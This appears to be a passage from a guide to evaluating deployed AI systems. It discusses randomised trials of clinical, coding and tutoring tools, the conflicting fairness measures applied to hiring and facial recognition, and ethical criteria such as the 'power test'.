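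ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that, in early results, radiologists had 44% less reading to do and 29% more cancers were detected in the AI-supported group. But detecting more cancers is not always a benefit, because screening also finds some slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson et al., 2026) examines *interval cancers*, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last one. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or roughly 82 and 93 women respectively.

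AI-supported screening met the trial's test for *non-inferiority*, meaning that it was not worse than the old method by more than a margin fixed in advance. This doesn't prove that it prevents interval cancers, since a difference of 11 women could easily be due to chance. Sensitivity was significantly higher than the control group's 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates, so AI support improved detection without raising the rate of false alarms. For a health service short of radiologists, doing at least as well with much less work is a good result. However, the trial took place in only one country, and interval cancers are an indirect measure of deaths.

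### A clinical assistant in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult. Penda's AI Consult tool reads the officer's notes during the visit and gives advice, including a red alert if the notes suggest something is seriously wrong.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports an early study of about 40,000 visits, in which officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Penda had actively encouraged officers to use it. The study measured errors in care but did not establish whether patients got better.

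Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then ran a cluster-randomised trial of a nearly identical tool. They randomised 103 officers at 16 clinics, rather than patients, because an officer could not realistically forget the tool's advice when treating patients without it. The officers could ignore the tool and received no incentive to use it, so the trial measured its effectiveness in ordinary use. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

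Treatment failed for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the 4,654 in the control group. But after adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The direction changes because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and only 24 in the control group, so the raw figures partly compare clinics with each other. The plausible effect runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the trial can't distinguish a small one from none.

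The other measurements suggest that the effect was lost because officers often didn't act on good advice. In a review of 2,000 visits, experts more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had AI. A panel examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in only 20% of those cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought their choice was unjustified 72% of the time.

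Better decisions might also have made little difference to this outcome. About 98% of patients in the control group avoided treatment failure without AI, and two weeks is too short for many benefits to appear. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

An average can also hide individual successes. Michigan Public (2026) reports that an officer named Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her catch a child's illness that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. The trial shows that such cases were too rare, or their benefits too slow to appear, to shift the 14-day results noticeably.

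Penda could still reasonably keep the tool. The model cost about four cents per patient and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, although the four-cent figure excludes the cost of building and running the rest of the system.

### Software developers and a moving baseline

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. It randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to be done with or without AI. According to *AI coding tools and productivity*, the developers took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. This gap is a strong reason not to judge a tool by asking its users how much time it saves.

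The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, according to Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less, but both confidence intervals included a slowdown of up to 9%.

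METR (2026) considers even these figures unreliable. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they would have to do some tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. The study therefore likely missed the people and tasks that benefit most from AI, which would make the estimated speedup too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who have several AI agents working at once are hard to time. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) quotes METR as saying that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much.

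AI had become current practice for these developers. An employer choosing a new coding tool can still run a fair trial by comparing it with the tools its staff already use, and few people would refuse to join. But that trial can't show how much AI as a whole has raised productivity, which might interest an economist. METR (2026) has also used surveys, which are cheap but rely on the kind of estimate that developers got wrong in the first trial.

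### AI tutors: why similar trials disagree

Results for AI tutors are the most mixed. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) pools 14 earlier experiments and finds an average gain of 0.19 *standard deviations*, a unit based on how widely students' scores vary. But the effects in four recent trials range from clear gains to a clear loss.

| Trial | How students used the AI | Measure | Effect, in standard deviations |
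|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 1,763 pupils | In pairs, during lessons their teacher had planned | Maths test by an outside organisation | +0.26 |
| Tennessee, 18 schools | Optional help during compulsory maths practice | The district's standard maths test | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| University of Maryland, 2,379 students | Optional help on the course website | Final course grades | −0.37 |
| 19 universities | In ways their instructors had designed | Mostly supervised written exams | +0.32 |

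In a trial of Gemini Guided Learning in Sierra Leone, researchers randomised 48 classrooms for eight weeks. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that the gain would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but it registered its analysis plan in advance and hired an outside organisation to write and run the tests. *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga, 2026) reports that the same teachers taught both groups. This removes differences between teachers, although a teacher might have put more energy into the lessons with the new technology.

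Google also describes the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning. That figure seems so large for eight weeks partly because pupils in poorer countries typically gain little in a year, so the standard deviations are a safer measure.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a trial in Tennessee that lasted two school years. Pupils who were behind in maths had sessions using Khan Academy's practice exercises together with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Their gains were similar to those earlier research found for Khan Academy without AI, so the tutor may have added nothing. The typical pupil messaged Khanmigo on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of sessions where they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

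Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, prefers a different figure from the same study, 0.14 standard deviations, which is the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. Khan founded the company, but there is also a methodological reason for his choice, because the lower figure includes pupils who left the sessions once their maths had improved. The higher figure is closer to efficacy, while a district that buys the programme should expect an effect nearer the lower one.

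The Maryland result is the most alarming and the hardest to believe. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomised 30 instructors. Among sections of the same course, grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower when students had access to the tutor. Across all courses the drop was 0.29, which was not significant at the usual 5% level. Participation in online course activities fell by 0.90. Nearly three-quarters of requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions.

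Yet the education professor Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the tool. If it affected only its users, their grades must have dropped by about 1.9 standard deviations to produce the overall fall of 0.29. A drop that large would take an average student to the bottom 3% of the class, which isn't credible when many users opened the chatbot only once. Perhaps the offer of a tutor changed how instructors taught, or encouraged students to use other chatbots. The result could also be due to chance, since the trial included only 30 instructors. The trial gave Maryland a good reason to hesitate before offering the tool to all 40,000 students, but it is weak evidence that AI tutoring harms learning.

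The tool, the teaching and the measure all differed between these trials, so comparing them can't isolate a cause. Each probably matters.

In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which Oreopoulos and Low describe, high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in a later exam without it. A version that acted as a tutor avoided this harm. Maryland's assistant gave direct answers by default, and only two instructors had it in tutoring mode at the end of term.

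The same experiment shows why the choice of measure matters, since a researcher who measured only performance on practice problems would have called unrestricted GPT-4 a success. Maryland's course grades are also a poor measure of learning, because instructors set them and probably reward some of the online participation that fell.

Differences in teaching are the most plausible explanation for much of the gap. In Sierra Leone, teachers built the AI into their lessons and classes used it for about 15 hours on average, while in Tennessee and Maryland students mostly had to ask it for help. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) supports this explanation and makes it unlikely that AI simply fails with university students. But getting students to use a tutor isn't enough. In Robinson and colleagues' trials, having a person encourage pupils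 increased use but, according to Oreopoulos and Low, did not raise achievement.

The baselines also differed. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, whereas control pupils in Tennessee had small-group lessons and often other maths software. The same tutor could do more good in Sierra Leone because there was more room for improvement.

### Are trials too slow?

The Kenyan trial illustrates the objection that trials are too slow for fast-changing models. It used GPT-4o, which was long out of date by the time the trial was published (26 June 2026, according to epocrates). Agweyu and colleagues enrolled all their patients in 12 weeks, finishing in July 2025, so most of the delay came from analysis and publication. Releasing results early would therefore solve much of the problem.

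Researchers can also design trials that allow for model updates. Google switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.0 Pro during the Sierra Leone trial and let classrooms use the update, as they normally would. The result describes a way of teaching with Gemini and doesn't show which version helped more. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, announced a guide to help others run similarly fast trials.

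Another option is a trial that keeps running. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigns students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. Researchers add new AI tutors as they become available instead of starting a new trial for each one. The study concludes that AI and human tutoring are equivalent, but it counts differences of up to 0.25 standard deviations as equivalent, a margin nearly as large as the whole gain in Sierra Leone.

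Some findings continue to apply when the model improves. A more capable Khanmigo would still have been of little use to pupils who never asked it anything, and Khan Academy has since redesigned it to start automatically. However, METR's first result went out of date within about a year.

Short trials can also miss later effects. An eight-week trial can't show whether pupils remember the maths a year later, and in Tennessee most of the gains came in the second year. A faster design doesn't help much with rare harms either, because a trial that needs 100,000 patients to detect a small change in deaths needs that many however quickly it finishes.

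## Measuring fairness in use

Evaluators can compare an AI system's results between subgroups in several reasonable ways, and a system that passes one fairness test can fail another.

### Four measures of fairness

Some AI systems select people for something good, such as a job interview, or something bad, such as a benefits fraud investigation. Each of the four common measures of fairness for these systems requires a different quantity to be equal across groups.

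| Measure | What must match between groups | Moral idea | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | People selected ÷ everyone in the group | Groups should share benefits and burdens equally | Groups that past disadvantage has held back |
| Equal error rates | True positive rate: people correctly selected ÷ everyone with the condition. False positive rate: people wrongly selected ÷ everyone without it | People in the same situation should run the same risk of a mistake | Ill people whom a system might miss, and innocent people it might accuse |
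| Equal predictive value | People correctly selected ÷ everyone selected | Selection should mean the same thing for everyone | People whom the system has selected and others will judge by it |
| Calibration | Among people with a given score, the share who have the condition; this should equal the score | A score should be equally good evidence about everyone | People whose risk a score might overstate or understate |

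The "condition" is whatever the system looks for, such as an illness, fraud or suitability for a job. The true positive rate is another name for sensitivity, and the false positive rate is 1 minus specificity.

Evaluators usually express differences in selection rates as an *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) explains how American regulators apply this ratio to employment. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant. An employer who interviews 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.7. A ratio that low can lead to an investigation, but it does not prove that the employer broke the law.

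The impact ratio is easy to calculate because it doesn't require knowing which applicants would have done the job well. This is also its weakness, since an employer could choose the best applicants from one group and the same proportion of the other group at random, and the ratio would still be 1.

A calibrated score can still have unequal predictive value across groups, because predictive value is calculated over everyone above a cut-off rather than at each score. This can happen if most of the selected people in one group are just above the cut-off and most of those in the other are far above it.

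### Why the measures conflict

The measures conflict when the prevalence of the condition, also called the *base rate*, differs between groups. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate, FPR its false positive rate and PPV its positive predictive value.

As a share of the group, the people correctly selected are p × TPR and the people wrongly selected are (1 − p) × FPR. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong selections for every correct one. So:

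(1 − p) × FPR = p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR, only p/(1 − p) can differ on the right side of the equation, so their false positive rates must differ whenever their base rates do. The table shows this for two groups of 1,000 people, with PPV and TPR both at 0.6.

| | Base rate 20% | Base rate 40% |
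|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 200 | 400 |
| Correctly selected | 120 | 240 |
| Wrongly selected | 80 | 160 |
| People without the condition | 800 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 26.7% |
| Selection rate | 20% | 40% |

If the system looks for fraud, an honest person in the second group is more than two and a half times as likely to be investigated as one in the first. Yet the people it flags are equally likely to have committed fraud in both groups, and it catches the same share of fraudsters in each.

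A developer could lower the false positive rate in the second group to 10%, but then either PPV or the share of fraudsters caught would have to change. If the system still caught 60% of the fraudsters there, PPV would rise to 80%, and an accusation would be stronger evidence against a member of that group than against a member of the other. If PPV stayed at 60%, the system would catch only 22.5% of the fraudsters. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the system makes no false accusations. Alsayed (2026), in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, credits earlier work by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues for the general finding that fairness measures are incompatible.

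### Choosing a measure

Evaluators cannot decide which measure to give up by mathematics alone, but a system's purpose often narrows the choice. When selection harms people, as it can in systems like the Amsterdam welfare model described in a later section, the false positive rate deserves the most weight because it measures how likely the system is to flag an innocent person. When selection brings help, the true positive rate matters more, because the people who lose out are those who need help but don't get it.

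Equal predictive value is useful when a professional considers the output alongside other evidence, because a doctor, for example, can then give an alarm the same weight for every patient. Equal selection rates make most sense when nobody can measure the condition well, or when base rates differ because of earlier unfair treatment.

Evaluators should choose the main fairness measure before they see the results, and publish results for the other measures too. Otherwise a vendor can report whichever one looks best. Evaluators should also publish each group's rates, not only the gaps between groups, because a developer can close a gap by making the system worse for the group it served better, without improving it for anyone.

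A better model can sometimes reduce the conflict between accuracy and fairness. Alsayed compared versions of a facial recognition model. Training it on batches of data that represented groups more evenly cut the largest gap in false positive rates from 30 percentage points to 21 and the largest gap in false negative rates from 69 to 42. Both gaps remained very large, but overall accuracy rose slightly, from 78% to 80%, so the developer did not have to trade accuracy for fairness. Focal loss, another common technique, lowered accuracy and left the gaps almost unchanged.

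### When the target is wrong

All the measures except selection rates depend on knowing who really has the condition. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, recall a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Using a closer measure of need would have raised Black patients' share of the extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

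An audit of error rates could easily have missed this. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 white and 1,000 Black patients, 300 in each group need extra care. Because of unequal spending, 200 of those white patients but only 100 of those Black patients have high costs. An algorithm that predicts high costs perfectly selects exactly these 300 people. If the audit checks the predictions against cost, the error rates are zero and the predictive value is 100% in both groups. Yet the algorithm finds 67% of the white patients who need extra care and 33% of the Black patients who do.

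The selection rates in this example, which give an impact ratio of 0.5, would have suggested a problem. But the developer could have truthfully replied that more of the white patients had high costs. To answer that, an evaluator has to compare the target with another indicator of the same construct, for example by counting the chronic illnesses of Black and white patients who have the same score.

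Ragnedda and Ruiu want every audit to state who chose the system's objective, what alternatives they considered and why the stand-in represents the real goal. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but a hospital could write a plausible justification for using cost as the stand-in without noticing the problem. Comparing patients with the same score is a stronger test.

### A hiring tool that passed on average

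Bommasani and colleagues analysed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. The data came from pymetrics, a company whose software screened applicants for 156 employers. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes their work as the first large-scale study of hiring algorithms in real use.

Applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model therefore assessed how closely applicants resembled existing staff, which may or may not indicate who would do the job well. Employers were unlikely to consider applicants further if the model did not recommend them.

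The company's own researchers had pooled all the applications and found no group below the four-fifths threshold. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled theirs. The models recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants, so the lowest impact ratio was 0.90.

They then tested each position separately, because American guidelines assess discrimination job by job. After correcting for the false alarms that come from running hundreds of tests, they found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions they could test and on Asian applicants in 5.3%. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. If the models had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most selected group in each of these positions, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

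Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explains the pattern to Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, with the example of a model that favours one group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. Suppose equal numbers of Black and white people apply for each kind of job:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
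|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 70% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Finance jobs | 40% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Both together | 55% | 55% | 1.00 |

The pooled figure doesn't show how Black applicants fare when they apply for finance jobs. Sorting jobs into broad occupations doesn't solve the problem either. Across management jobs in the pymetrics data, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, but 15% of the individual positions had an adverse impact on them. Bommasani and colleagues note that official guidance on New York City's audit law, which a later section covers, appears to call for pooling the data.

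Besides adverse impact on a group, another kind of unfairness can arise when many employers buy from one vendor, because the same person may be rejected everywhere. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendations, more than if the decisions had been independent. One reason is that the vendor, pymetrics, stored an applicant's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days.

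To test whether these applicants were simply unemployable, the researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. Each of the 939 people with usable results was recommended by at least 52 models. In a simulation where people applied to a wider but still realistic range of jobs, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent.

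The study covers a single vendor with an unusual, game-based method, so the percentages may not apply to tools that read CVs. But pooling results across jobs can hide unfairness in any tool used for many jobs.

### People and outcomes missing from the records

Race was missing for about 60% of the pymetrics applicants, partly because employers decided whether the company could ask. The researchers tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race, and 772 of the 1,746 positions qualified for the comparison of Black applicants. They expect that they undercounted the harm as a result, which is likely for the total. But people who state their race may differ from people who don't, so the ratio for any particular position could be too high or too low.

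An evaluator can ask people to volunteer demographic information, such as their race, and withhold it from whoever makes the decisions. Guessing race from names or addresses is easier, but wrong guesses put people in the wrong groups, which can hide a real gap between those groups. Bommasani and colleagues did not have people's names and did not try to guess their race.

Outcomes are also missing for rejected people. An employer can estimate predictive value once it sees how well its new staff perform, but it can't calculate true or false positive rates for all applicants because it never learns how the rejected ones would have performed. The pymetrics study had no measure of applicants' quality, so selection rates were the only one of the four measures it could use.

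One solution is to let a small random sample of low-scoring people through. An employer could, at little cost, interview 2% of the applicants the system rejects, but a hospital can't randomly withhold treatment from patients to see whether an alarm was right. Shadow deployment is of limited help, because outcomes are still known only for the people the old process selected.

### How a threshold changes the verdict

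British police have the same difficulty with facial recognition. In *live* recognition, cameras scan passers-by and alert officers when a face resembles one on a watchlist. Nobody knows how many wanted people the cameras miss on a busy street. In *retrospective* recognition, officers search stored custody photos for a match to a picture of an unknown suspect.

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, avoids this problem by using volunteers whose identities it knows. It has pictures of 401 people, mostly actors and extras, and some police cadets. Its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) used these pictures to test the retrospective software behind the Police National Database. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold.

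| Group | True positives at 0.9 | True positives at 0.8 | False positives at 0.9 | False positives at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 91.3% | 98.7% | 0% | 0.04% |
| Asian | 97.9% | 99.4% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Black | 86.9% | 99.2% | 0% | 5.5% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 99.4% | 0% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 98.9% | 0% | 0.4% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches, but it was least likely to find Black people who were in the database. At 0.8, it found nearly everyone, and almost all the false matches came from searches for Asian and Black people. An auditor who looked only at false positives would therefore approve the software at 0.9 and reject it at 0.8, while one who looked only at true positives might do the reverse. The results at 0.8 also differed greatly between Black women and Black men, which the combined figure for Black people does not show.

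The victim of a false match is somebody in the database who happens to look like the suspect. How often this happens to each group depends on both the software and whom the police search for. NPL calculated who would be the closest wrong match at a looser threshold of 0.7. If police searched equally often for each group, the closest wrong match would be a Black woman in 37% of searches with a false match. If searches followed arrest figures, Black women's share would fall to 9% and white men's would rise from 4% to 29%. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often police actually search for each group.

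Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained that a more accurate version of the system produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use one known to be biased.

Live recognition shows a similar effect. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of the volunteers walking past police cameras, about ten times each, during real deployments in London and Cardiff. NPL calls a system "equitable" if any statistically significant difference between groups has negligible consequences for the people affected. It also cites police guidance that there should usually be fewer than one false alert per 1,000 people who pass the camera and are not on the watchlist.

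With a watchlist of 18,000 faces and a threshold of 50, the estimated false match rate was about 1 in 1,900 overall, which meets the guidance. The rate for Black women was about 1 in 375, which does not, and NPL judged the system not equitable. With 1,800 faces and the same threshold, NPL judged it equitable. A shorter watchlist gives fewer chances of a false match, so the estimated rate for Black women fell to about 1 in 3,700, although the relative gap between the groups had not changed. On a street where 3,000 Black women walk past in a day, the longer watchlist would produce about eight false alerts and the shorter one fewer than one.

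At a threshold of 55, NPL judged Corsight's system equitable with either watchlist. Computer Weekly describes an earlier NPL test of a rival system, NeoFace, in which lower thresholds also produced significantly more false positives for Black people.

### Small numbers and conflicting studies

The favourable verdict at 55 rests on only seven false alerts, which came from three people: an Asian man, a Black man and a Black woman. The group averages imply that the woman set off five of them. With so few cases, a test of statistical significance was unlikely to detect any but a very large difference. The unfavourable verdict at 50 also rests on little evidence, with only 21 alerts from ten people.

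A rate of zero in a small group is weak evidence. If none of 60 women sets off a false alert, the true rate for such women could still be as high as 5%. Evaluators should therefore decide beforehand how large a gap between groups would matter, and publish a confidence interval for each subgroup. If the intervals allow for a gap that large, evaluators should report that they don't yet know whether one exists.

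Essex Police, which uses Corsight's system, commissioned studies from both the University of Cambridge and NPL, and their results differed. At the threshold of 55, the Cambridge researchers found that the system identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. NPL's figure was 89%. Both studies found that the system was best at recognising Black men, but only the Cambridge researchers found the difference statistically significant.

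In *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, Wilding and Booth describe the cameras as more likely to "target" Black people. More precisely, the system was more likely to identify a Black person correctly than a white person. This gap in true positive rates can be a burden or a benefit, because it makes a Black person wanted by the police more likely to be arrested than an equally wanted white person, but a missing Black person more likely to be rescued.

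Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) explains that the force paused its deployments after the Cambridge study, took advice and then chose a threshold of 55. The Police Chief Scientific Adviser had told the force that lowering the threshold to 51 would raise the identification rate by 1.7 percentage points, which might not justify the extra false alarms.

The force also writes that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification, which is too strong. Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* quotes the Cambridge report as stating that four of its six false positives involved Black people, who made up 23.8% of the observations. If the six alerts were independent, an imbalance that large would happen by chance about 3% of the time. They may not have been independent, as NPL's experience with one volunteer shows, and the Cambridge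 researchers call the finding "suggestive rather than conclusive".

Essex Police does not routinely record the demographic make-up of its watchlists because, it says, it selects people only on crime data and intelligence. But NPL points out that a watchlist's make-up can affect which groups get false alerts. Without that record, the force will find it hard to tell whether NPL's results, which come from a balanced watchlist, apply to its own deployments.

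### What staff do with the output

Neither NPL test covers the officers who decide whether to act on a match. The British government's *Summary* (2025) of the database test says that everyone who uses the database receives training. However, Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a Guardian article, reports that inspectors found investigators who did not know that a match was only a lead, and that some made too few checks before acting on one.

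The inspectors' findings do not show that officers were more careless with one group than another. But even if officers were equally careless with every group, failing to catch one false match in ten, for example, the group with more false matches would still suffer more wrongful arrests.

Staff can also introduce a gap that the system didn't have. Suppose a hiring tool recommends half the applicants from each of two groups. Managers interview everyone it recommends, plus 40% of the applicants it rejected from one group and 10% of those it rejected from the other. The interview rates are then 70% and 55%, and the impact ratio falls from 1 to 0.79. An audit of the software alone would miss this gap. Bommasani and colleagues cite one study in which people who used algorithmic recommendations made more discriminatory decisions than people did alone, and others in which following the recommendations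 led to better or less conventional hires. They couldn't check which happened at pymetrics' clients.

Evaluators should therefore record both the system's output and the final decision, and calculate the fairness measures for each. Essex Police was right to review what happened after its alerts, including arrests. The force reports no sign of a disparity, but its account gives no figures.

### Testing a chatbot for unequal treatment

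A chatbot usually doesn't select people, so selection rates are of little use in evaluating it, but it may still give some people worse answers. An evaluator can test for this by adapting the *correspondence study*, in which researchers send employers matched applications that differ in details such as the applicant's name. Bommasani and colleagues describe the largest such study in the United States, in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 applications to 108 big companies and found discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7% of positions.

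For a chatbot that gives health advice, the test could work like this:

1. Collect 500 real questions from users who have agreed to it, and remove anything that identifies them.
2. Write two versions of each question that differ only in a cue to the person's group, such as a name.
3. Send both versions through the public product in random order, using new accounts so that earlier conversations don't affect the answers.
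4. Remove the cues from the answers and ask clinicians whether each one recommends urgent care.
5. Compare the two answers within each pair.

Suppose the clinicians find the same recommendation in 440 pairs. In 40 others, the chatbot recommended urgent care only for the version with a typically white name, and in the remaining 20 only for the version with a typically Black name. The 60 mismatches alone don't show that the names mattered, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. But if the names made no difference, the mismatches should split roughly evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. The clinicians should also judge which answers were right, since the chatbot might be sending one group to hospital unnecessarily.

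A test on the live product covers the system's real settings and safeguards, and real questions make the model less likely to detect that it is being tested. The evaluator should use many names, because a single name also suggests an age and a social class. The operator should repeat the test after major updates, because audits go out of date (see the section on monitoring).

Matched questions miss unfairness that comes from how people write. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), whom Bommasani and colleagues cite, found that language models make racist judgements about people based on their dialect, even when nobody mentions race. An evaluator can add versions of each question in different dialects or in the English of someone still learning it. Longer conversations are harder to match, because the two versions diverge as soon as the chatbot gives different replies. The evaluator would instead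 have to follow consenting users from each group and compare what they decide to do.

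## Turning ethical principles into criteria that can be checked

Even if the visit summariser works well for everyone, patients may object that nobody asked before recording them, or that nobody will correct a mistake in the summary. Measures of performance and fairness do not register such complaints, which concern five further things:

- *Autonomy* is people's ability to form their own judgements and act on them.
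- *Privacy* is their control over who learns what about them.
- *Consent* is their agreement, given beforehand, to a use they understand.
- *Contestability* is a practical way for them to challenge a decision and get it corrected.
- *Legitimacy of purpose* is whether the operator has good reasons, and the authority, to pursue its aim at all.

Researchers at Oxford's Saïd Business School (2022) collected 106 controversies over AI. Half concerned privacy, 30% bias and 14% decisions that nobody could explain. In one case, the AI company DeepMind used the records of 1.6 million patients of a London hospital trust to develop an app, and neither the trust nor DeepMind had explicitly told the patients. Controversies are a poor guide to how common each problem is, because privacy breaches may attract more attention.

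### Three kinds of criterion

Ethical criteria come in three kinds, which need different evidence.

| Kind | What it asks | For the visit summariser | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior question | Should anyone do this at all? | Is recording every consultation justified if a doctor's own notes would do? | Reasons, alternatives, legal authority, the views of the people affected |
| Process requirement | Do people get the protections they are owed? | Can patients refuse the recording or correct the summary, and do their requests succeed? | Records, test requests |
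| Outcome indicator | What happens to people's interests in use? | Do doctors stop checking the summaries? | Observation of real use |

A good result on one kind of criterion can't make up for a bad result on another. For example, a patient who was recorded without agreeing to it has grounds for complaint even if no harm follows. Evaluators should first ask whether the system's purpose is acceptable, because a fair procedure doesn't justify a purpose that nobody should pursue. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) propose using validity to decide whether a predictive task is justified before anyone builds the tool.

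Evaluators have to check process requirements in practice as well as on paper. Suppose an agency refuses 2,000 benefit claims, 40 people appeal and 30 of them win. The 75% success rate may mean that appeals work well, or that the agency makes many mistakes and most of the other 1,960 people never learned how to appeal. To find out, an evaluator could have caseworkers re-examine a random sample of 200 uncontested refusals. If 20 were wrong, about 196 people have lost money through uncorrected mistakes, compared with the 30 who got theirs back.

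### An accurate and equal system with an unwelcome aim

Suppose a city's housing agency predicts which tenants will fall behind on their rent so it can start eviction proceedings early. The predictions are accurate, and the error rates are the same for every group. But the tenants reject the aim and want the agency to use the same predictions to offer advice and hardship payments instead.

The agency could meet every process requirement by notifying tenants, showing them their data and letting them appeal to a human official. Nearly all the appeals would fail, because the predictions are right and appeals succeed only if the agency made a mistake. An outcome indicator would show evictions rising, but the agency might count that as success. Neither kind of criterion addresses the tenants' complaint, which is about the prior question.

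The tenants' objection doesn't settle the matter by itself, since speeding drivers also object to speed cameras. But an evaluator can check whether the agency has legal authority for early evictions, whether it considered the gentler use of the same predictions, and whether tenants had a say before the decision. If the agency never considered the alternative, it hasn't established that it should use the predictions for early evictions at all, and low error rates don't justify going ahead.

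### The power test

Ragnedda and Ruiu, who discuss the algorithm that mistook healthcare costs for need, want every important audit to cover this ground. They worry about audits that begin after an institution has already chosen the objective. Such an audit can give a political choice the authority of a technical certificate, even if the auditors are honest. They call this "bias laundering" and propose a "power test" of four questions:

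1. Who defined the problem, and what would happen without automation?
2. Who controls the data, the model and the computing infrastructure? A public body's contract should guarantee access to incident reports and independent testing, and say whether the body can change supplier without losing essential data.
3. Who benefits, and who bears the errors? This includes costs that the system shifts onto people, such as the time a claimant spends on an appeal.
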